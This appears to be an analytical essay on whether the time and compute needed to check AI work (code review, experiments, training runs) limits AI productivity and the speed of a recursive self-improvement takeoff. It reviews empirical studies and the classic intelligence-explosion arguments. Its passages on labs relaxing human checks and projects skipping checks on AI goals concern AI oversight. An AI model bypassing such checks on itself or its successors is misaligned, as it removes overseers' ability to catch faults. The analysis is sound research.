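Applying these shares to the totals gives a rough estimate of how much checking people did. The number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore kept examining code closely at about the same rate, and the company handled the rest through silent approvals and AI reviewers. If it had still required a commented human review for the same share of changes, its output could have grown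 only a little faster than the number of reviewers, unless each reviewer had done more.

Whether checking became more efficient or the company just did less of it depends on how good the AI reviewers were. The available signs are reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower-appearing defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been chance. That fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

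When people reviewed AI-written changes, the time from the first human review to merging was about 20% longer than for other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments, but the changes didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and those may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review and people often steered the AI agent instead of reviewing its code independently. On this evidence, AI authorship has made human review less common but hasn't made reviewing a given change any quicker.

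Some developers want to abolish human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between those who think human review is the obstacle to the promised gains from AI and those who think people must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. This removes the wait for a reviewer, but the automated checks then have to catch whatever the reviewer would have caught.

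Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code reaches users. They combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Commits, the individual changes that developers save, rose by 40% with AI that completes lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

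Amdahl's law implies that if coding became 2.8 times as fast, releases became 1.3 times as frequent, and the rest of the work did not speed up, coding must have been about 36% of the work behind a release. Infinitely fast coding could then increase releases by no more than 56%. This is a rough estimate, since developers using AI may save smaller or less useful changes. The remaining 64% is an upper limit on the share that checking could take, because it would also include deciding what to build and persuading colleagues to agree.

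Demirer and colleagues also estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how readily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate is 0.25, so adding AI effort helps only to a limited extent without more human effort. This estimate reflects how people worked with the tools they had, and it could rise if people came to trust AI with the later stages of a release.

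### When the result has no score

Software developers can at least run a program to see whether it works, and some AI research can be checked in a similar way. For example, agents have beaten human experts at improving the training of small language models, where each trial ends with an automatic score. But researchers also have to choose which hypotheses to test and decide what evidence would settle a question, and no program can score these choices.

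In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data a model receives. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. On a scale of one to six, they gave one of the agent's papers a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

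The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but they were much worse at judging what their experiments showed. They began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. In the study of changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". A test too small to detect a real effect will reject good ideas along with bad ones. Both agents had money for larger tests, since they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

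The agents could also have their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, including a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the human experts later found. It was still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Even the sound criticisms helped little, because the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing a better study.

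Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would help anyone trying to automate the check. The experiment can't show this because it included two bad papers and no good one, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

A repeat of the second task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also resulted in a paper that deserved rejection, but the budget problem was different. The agent spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and began testing a promising one on a larger scale only when little was left. Checking each paper also took days of work by an expert on its exact question, which is why the study covers only two.

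Ordinary peer review takes less time from each expert but is much less reliable. NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. So an AI research system that used conference acceptance as its test would learn slowly, and it could also succeed by submitting many papers until some were accepted by chance.

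The study has obvious limits. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge. The researchers could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research, but they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. They also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. If most of it comes from improving scores, the agents' poor judgement may hardly matter.

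AI companies report more encouraging results about their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but left this out of its 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and safety. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement, using a language model to judge which sessions succeeded. Both claims may well be true, but they are self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial got their own estimates of time saved wrong.

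### Experiments as checks

A new training algorithm needs trial runs however good the researcher's judgement is, and small runs can mislead, as Fairthorne warned Good. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, might be bad for the much larger GPT-4. Measured progress also depends on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic advances made the main stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over three years, those rates would compound to 3.4 times at small scale and nearly 16 times at large scale. A laboratory that tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement, though for a particular change, small tests could just as easily overstate the gain.

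Suppose a laboratory compares ten new algorithms with its current one, and each training run uses a tenth of the computing that its largest model needed. Together, the eleven runs use slightly more computing than the largest model did. If the next model needs ten times as much computing, the same tests use only a hundredth of that amount, and the laboratory learns less from them about the new model. To keep testing at a tenth of the scale, the laboratory needs ten times as much computing for the same ten algorithms. The computing needed for this kind of check therefore grows with the models, unless the laboratory learns to predict their behaviour from relatively smaller tests.

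Outside estimates suggest that AI companies already use most of their research and development computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

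Only some of that is validation, because researchers also run experiments to look for ideas, and one experiment may both suggest an idea and test it. Nobody outside the companies knows how the 90% divides up. But even if only a third of it went to testing proposed changes, checking would use three times as much computing as the final training runs.

### Experiments in models of takeoff

Economists who model an AI takeoff usually ask how well thinking can substitute for computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this by looking at how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as the price of computing changed relative to wages.

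If total computing is what matters, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, which means that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computers. The estimate falls to −0.10 if progress depends instead on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

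The same records can support both conclusions because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. Computing became cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought more of it per employee, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But the models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so a single experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not do without such experiments.

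These estimates come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This implies that the number of experiments at the size of the largest model never changed, so they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its computing for experiments implies that it used nine times as much for experiments as for training, rather than a third as much, although the two figures may define training differently.

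Neither version of the model separates checking from other uses of computing. The version based on large experiments comes closer to including a validation cost, because it makes testing require more computing as AI models grow. But it counts experiments and doesn't account for how long each takes. Its parameter for the efficiency lost when more research happens in parallel doesn't set a minimum time.

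Cunningham and colleagues merge the inputs further. When they apply their model to data, they combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Progress in AI then accelerates by itself, without growth in outside inputs, if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

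Each response is a percentage change divided by the percentage change that caused it. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The cost of checking affects this condition in two ways. Researchers achieved past growth in efficiency while paying for experiments and failures, so the return to research already reflects the cost of checking at the time. Checking also affects how much research effort rises with capability. Suppose experiments take up 60% of spending, and AI makes everything else 10% more productive but leaves the experiments unchanged. Research effort then rises by only about 4%. Neither factor shows how much of the research cost was for checking, or whether that part will grow faster than the rest.

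Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Becker and colleagues found such reports wrong by about 40 percentage points in early 2025. With errors that large, the gap between 9% and 15% isn't reassuring, but it isn't alarming either, because most of the reports were too optimistic.

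Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments. They mention attempts by Whitfill and Wu and by Eth and Davidson, who also used past progress in software to estimate whether improvements sustain themselves. They say those estimates are too low for self-sustaining acceleration unless AI adds another feedback loop by doing research itself. That loop would also have to include the experiments, or the people and machines that run them would limit it.

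*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for a limit of this kind. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. With a human workforce of L and an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 between tasks, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however much computing is available. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and a workforce that hands nine-tenths of its tasks to AI can become at most ten times as productive. With σ at 0.25, the figure that Demirer and colleagues found for software, the limit is about 21 times. (Their estimate is for AI and human effort in making software, so using it here is only an illustration.) If AI could do 99% of the tasks, the limit would be about 460 times.

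Checking remains part of the human share of the work as long as people insist on doing it themselves. The software company that He and colleagues studied insisted on human checks less and less as its output grew, and an AI laboratory in a race would have the same reason to relax them. If AI took over every task, including checking, the limit set by human work would disappear, but the laboratory would still have to wait for its training runs to finish.

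## Whether the omission favoured a fast takeoff

If a builder's last ten houses took 200 days each, that figure includes the weeks the concrete spent hardening, even if he never thought about them. If he then hires ten times as many workers and promises the next house in twenty days, he has made a mistake, because concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength and extra workers don't speed that up. The promise might still come true if he is also switching to ready-made foundations and didn't mention it.

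Leaving a cost out of a forecast biases it when three things hold:

1. No quantity in the forecast already contains the cost in full. (The builder's twenty days contain a tenth of the hardening.)
2. The cost does not fall as fast as the costs the forecaster did count.
3. No advantage that the forecaster also left out makes up for it.

For the omission to favour a fast takeoff, an argument must also include a forecast of how quickly the improvements will come. Good's 1965 paper gives no dates for the successors of the first ultraintelligent machine, so omitting the experiments leaves his argument incomplete but cannot bias it towards a fast takeoff. The same is true of Chalmers's induction until he adds the words "soon after". Good's "very short transition period" of 1959 is a vague forecast, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky make much more definite ones.

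### How much checking each forecast has room for

The omission does little to weaken the claim that an explosion will happen at all. If every machine designs a better one and then spends ten years checking it, the machines still get better. The claim would be in doubt only if checking became much harder as intelligence rose, or if designers skipped it and accepted too many bad changes.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad attacks a stronger claim, which requires a sustained period of accelerating growth. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, gives the hypothesis's usual timescale as months or years at most. Chalmers officially claimed only decades, so twenty years is consistent with his view.

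The table shows how long a check could last under forecasts that give a timescale, again assuming a takeoff of twenty successive generations.

| Whole takeoff | Time for each generation | A check that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 18 months | Several large training runs |
| 5 years | 3 months | One three-month training run, if designing took no time |
| 1 year | 18 days | Three days of self-play, which the program AlphaGo Zero needed to master Go |
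| 1 week | 8.4 hours | One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which never retrained its language model |
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | A comparison of two compilers' output |

A takeoff forecast to last years leaves time for a good deal of checking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, claims that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If "a few" means five, research has to go twenty times as fast, and consecutive waits that nobody can shorten could make up at most five of the hundred years. That seems possible for software but much harder for medicines whose effects take a decade to appear.

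A forecast of a takeoff within days or hours can be right only if every check in the chain of self-improvements is short, or if the machines do without the long ones.

### The case for bias

Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all knew about the need for checking. Good described the experiments that the first machine would need, Bostrom calculated what it would take to evaluate the creatures in a simulated evolution, and Yudkowsky wanted a nearly perfect check of an AI's goals. But none of them estimated how long it would take to find out whether a successor worked once machines were improving their own abilities, the stage at which progress accelerates in their accounts. Nothing in those accounts would therefore stop the time between generations from shrinking to hours.

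The omission also causes the largest errors in the boldest forecasts, which assume the fastest designers. Suppose each check takes a month. If designing a successor also takes a month, a forecast that leaves out checking is wrong by a factor of two. If designing takes an hour, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 700, because twenty generations would take twenty months rather than twenty hours.

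Yudkowsky once estimated how much the need for experiments would slow AI progress, and his estimate supports the charge that the omission favoured a fast takeoff. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast in a virtual world, where they had computers but could do no new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to make most of their AI experiments smaller to save time and computing. He guessed that progress might then speed up by a factor of only 50.

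So when Yudkowsky counted experiments, he gave up 95% of the speed-up. At fifty times the present pace, ten years of research would take about ten weeks. That would be astonishing, but it would not be hours. (His researchers are only faster than ours, and cleverer ones would presumably lose less.)

Even a fiftyfold speedup may be too high an estimate. By Amdahl's law, researchers who think 1,000 times as fast can speed research up fiftyfold only if their thinking now takes up 98% of the time. In the same passage, Yudkowsky guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed research up by at most a factor of five, and a fivefold gain would mean that computing takes up 80% of the time. These shares total 178%, so both guesses can be right only if fast researchers can replace a great deal of computing with thought. Whitfill and Wu's estimates did not settle whether researchers can do this.

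### Does recalcitrance already include it?

Bostrom's equation accounts for checking, because recalcitrance by definition includes every drag on improvement. But his forecast depends on recalcitrance being low, and the definition doesn't show that it is.

Thorstad examines five reasons he finds in Bostrom for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low. He considers improvements to emulated brains, more content, and more hardware plausible reasons but over-interpreted. On content, for instance, humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and its gains from that knowledge have been limited. He thinks the other two reasons, a single missing insight and a shift to general reasoning, do little more than restate the hope of an explosion. Bostrom doesn't offer any of the five as a reason to think that checking will be easy, although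 adding hardware does require little checking.

Bostrom's worked example more plausibly includes the effort of checking, because its starting rate comes from real engineering. Thorstad objects that Bostrom wrongly assumed a roughly constant design effort. Keeping chips improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

This damages the example less than Thorstad suggests. Chips that double their transistors every two years improve about three millionfold over that period. If capacity means transistors, recalcitrance still fell greatly, roughly as capacity to the power −0.8 instead of Bostrom's −1. With that exponent in the equation, growth still reaches infinity by a definite date. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance was rising also depends on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. He has some evidence for this claim,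 since exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

The eighteenfold increase includes whatever the chip engineers spent on testing, so Bostrom's curve roughly accounts for the effort of checking, but not for a fixed waiting time. The appeal to recalcitrance is therefore a good answer only if checking is mostly work rather than waiting.

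### Copies, simulations and parallel tests

The reply that checking will be quick for a digital mind has more substance. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon list the advantages such a mind would have over a human one. It could use more computing power, communicate faster, and fit longer chains of reasoning into the same time. People could copy and edit it easily, and its copies could share the same goals.

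Copying overcomes a weakness in human judgement described in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by Kaj Sotala. Sotala reviews research on how people become experts and concludes that practice does little without feedback. He reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose members perform well, such as weather forecasters and test pilots, and those whose members perform badly, such as parole officers and personnel selectors. Choosing a successor resembles personnel selection, but a personnel manager seldom learns how the rejected applicants would have done, whereas a machine could give every candidate the same work and compare the results. Because the candidates are easy to edit, it could also make two that differ in a single change.

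Running many copies also helps to find rare faults. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contrasts human experience, which each person gathers alone and in sequence, with that of AI systems, which developers can pool from many systems running at once. If a fault appears about once in a million hours of use, a single copy would take 114 years, on average, to find it, while a million copies would take about an hour. But a fault that appears only after a copy has run for a year would take a year to find, however many copies were running. Shared goals also help only up to a point, because a thousand identical examiners can trust one another's reports but will all miss the same faults.

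Simulation helps less in checking a new AI than in checking a bridge. Engineers simulate a bridge because that takes less work than building it. A new AI is already a program, so simulating it exactly means running it, which saves no time. An approximate simulation can be quicker, but someone then has to check whether it leaves out anything important, which is the same as Fairthorne's problem with small networks.

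Sotala argues that learners can get feedback without interacting with the world. Chess players spend more time predicting grandmasters' moves in published games than playing, and an AI could test its predictions about people against the enormous record of online conversations. He expects physics to need new experiments but thinks an AI could largely master fields such as mathematics and software security from existing material. This makes a quick rise in those abilities quite believable. It gives less reason to expect a quick check of a successor with a new design, because there is no existing record of how that design performs.

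An AI that predicts well would still need fewer tests. Sotala cites as evidence the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. A designer that much better at prediction than its rivals could discard many bad proposals without testing them. However, the organisers had to wait for the events to learn who the best forecasters were.

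Sotala concludes that it remains plausible for AI to become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no practical lower bound on the time needed. This is a modest claim, and his own account suggests a possible source for such a bound. He expects an AI to learn faster through theoretical research and "in-house experiments", and if those experiments have to run one after another, the time they take is a lower bound.

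This reply removes much of the delay from checking, mainly because many tests can run at the same time. That may be enough to support a forecast that takeoff will take years, but a takeoff in hours would also require each test to be short.

### Projects that skip the check

If some projects check their upgrades and others don't, the reckless ones may pull ahead and set the speed of the takeoff. This is a strong reply for checks on goals, but a project that skips checks on competence may end up with a worse designer.

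Competition does favour recklessness in one way, because when there are many reckless projects, a few will get lucky. In the earlier example, a good change adds 10% to a system's ability and a bad one removes 20%. If 60% of changes are good, and a hundred reckless projects each make ten changes and keep them all, the typical project ends up with about 73% of its original ability. A careful project that considers ten changes and keeps only the good ones typically reaches 177%. But about five of the hundred reckless projects will have nine or ten good changes and reach at least 189%, without stopping to test anything.

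A reckless project is less likely to win by luck in a longer race. After fifty changes each, it would need at least 45 good ones to beat a careful project with a typical record, and the chance that any of the hundred reckless projects does so is well under 1%. But the careful project also takes longer to make its fifty changes, so slow checks prolong the reckless projects' advantage.

Checking still takes resources in this example, even though the projects are reckless. The race serves as the test because it shows which projects are ahead, and finding the five successes uses up the resources of the ninety-five projects that fail. Evolution works in much the same way. Whether an AI industry could do the same depends on how many projects it can support at the frontier, and a hundred is probably far more than it could.

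A project with a very reliable designer can gain by skipping slow checks without relying on luck. Some takeoffs may well therefore move faster than their improvements can be checked, once they have produced such a designer.

### Advantages that the classic texts also left out

The classic arguments also left out factors that could make a takeoff faster. Drexler thinks self-modification is the wrong default picture of how AI systems improve, because a central service that pools data from many systems can build better upgrades. If he is right, accounts of a single machine rewriting itself understated one source of speed. Yudkowsky points to another in AlphaGo Zero, which went from nothing to far beyond the best human players in three days by playing against itself. It had a simpler design than its predecessor and used nothing he would call recursive self-improvement.

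These advantages can offset the missing checks only if they shorten the takeoff. More money and more data might bring human-level AI sooner, but that wouldn't shorten the takeoff. Even during the takeoff, faster design makes almost no difference once checks take up nearly all of each generation's time.

Larger steps would shorten the takeoff. At three months per generation, a thousandfold increase takes over 18 years in steps of 10%. If each generation were four times as capable as the last, it would take five generations, or fifteen months. Chalmers's example used small steps, but his argument does not require them. However, a system four times as capable as its examiner is harder to examine than one that is 10% better, so larger steps may lengthen the check. Even fifteen months is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. For the takeoff to last only a week, each of the five generations would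 have to take less than a day and a half.

### How near the critics came

Critics of the intelligence explosion have given many reasons to expect slower growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into doubts about growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on recursive self-improvement, and faults in how the arguments are presented. It divides the bottlenecks into those of computing, physics and knowledge, and the work of checking self-improvements could belong to any of the three.

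Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is Amdahl's law again, and it would apply unchanged to checking. His examples are the parts of an algorithm, such as search and storage, and the physical work behind better hardware, such as mining and building factories. He doesn't mention testing the result.

Thorstad unintentionally comes closer when he argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Thorstad takes this as a sign that the easy discoveries had already been made. But a drug company's research budget also pays for clinical trials, including trials of drugs that fail, so part of the decline may come from more expensive checking. The figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed. The same ambiguity affects his other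 example, in which developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while the growth of crop yields slowed. Plant breeders also have to check their work, and they must wait for a new variety of wheat to grow before they can test it.

One reply to Thorstad is that standard economic models can produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas keep getting harder to find, provided that AI can do most of the work and growth funds ever more AI workers. Thorstad can accommodate this, since diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt and he asks for a strong argument on the other side. Like the appeal to recalcitrance, the reply works for checks that take effort but not for checks that consist of waiting.

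Bottlenecks are also central to Chollet's case. In an interview on the AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His essay gives several examples: smarter parts are harder to coordinate, researchers need ever longer training, and science has made only linear progress although it constantly improves its own tools. Slow testing of new designs would be a natural addition to these examples.

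Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet is also the best reason not to overstate the case for bias. Chollet had argued that intelligence depends on experience of a particular environment. Yudkowsky agreed that a system needs some experience to get from general ability to a specific skill, but asked why it should need three decades of experience rather than three days. Needing some experience does not imply needing a lot, and likewise, showing that Good or Bostrom left out a cost does not show that the cost is large. Yudkowsky added that intelligent agents look for ways round their bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy still grows.

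Thorstad would put the burden of proof on whoever predicts the explosion, and Yudkowsky puts it on whoever claims that something will slow it down. On checking, both sides have a burden. Someone who predicts a takeoff in hours has to give a reason to think the checks will take minutes, and someone who says a takeoff must last decades has to name a check that will still take months or years whatever the machines do.

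*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that comes close to the problem of checking. Walsh argued that nobody is sure how to measure intelligence, so growth that looks explosive on one scale may look ordinary on another. He was addressing people who forecast an explosion, but a machine trying to improve itself has the same difficulty in practice, because it has to decide which of two designs to keep. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an unfinished catalogue on a forum, includes another objection that comes close, which is that intelligence requires experience and learning, and this limits how quickly even a machine can improve its own intelligence.

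In Drexler's account, AI improves through services that develop other services, and these explicitly include criticism by competing teams, testing before release and assessment afterwards. Developers pool data from many systems, build an upgrade, test it and release it. Each released version can remain unchanged while in use, which keeps test results valid for longer because the system in use is the one that passed.

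Yet Drexler expects improvement to be "potentially swift" and sees no obvious limit to its pace. He also argues that human oversight need not slow it, because people can guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop. Since he includes testing and still expects rapid improvement, the omission can't be the only reason others expected a fast takeoff. But he describes testing as one of the tasks that AI will automate and, like the classic authors, doesn't say how long an automated test would take.

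More recent work gives verification a larger role. But Catalini, Hui and Wu, like Liang, write about people checking the output of machines, whereas in an intelligence explosion the machines would check their successors. Burtsev's model of successive AI improvements is closer to the classic argument, but it combines the losses from evaluation and integration in a single share, so it has no separate term for checking.
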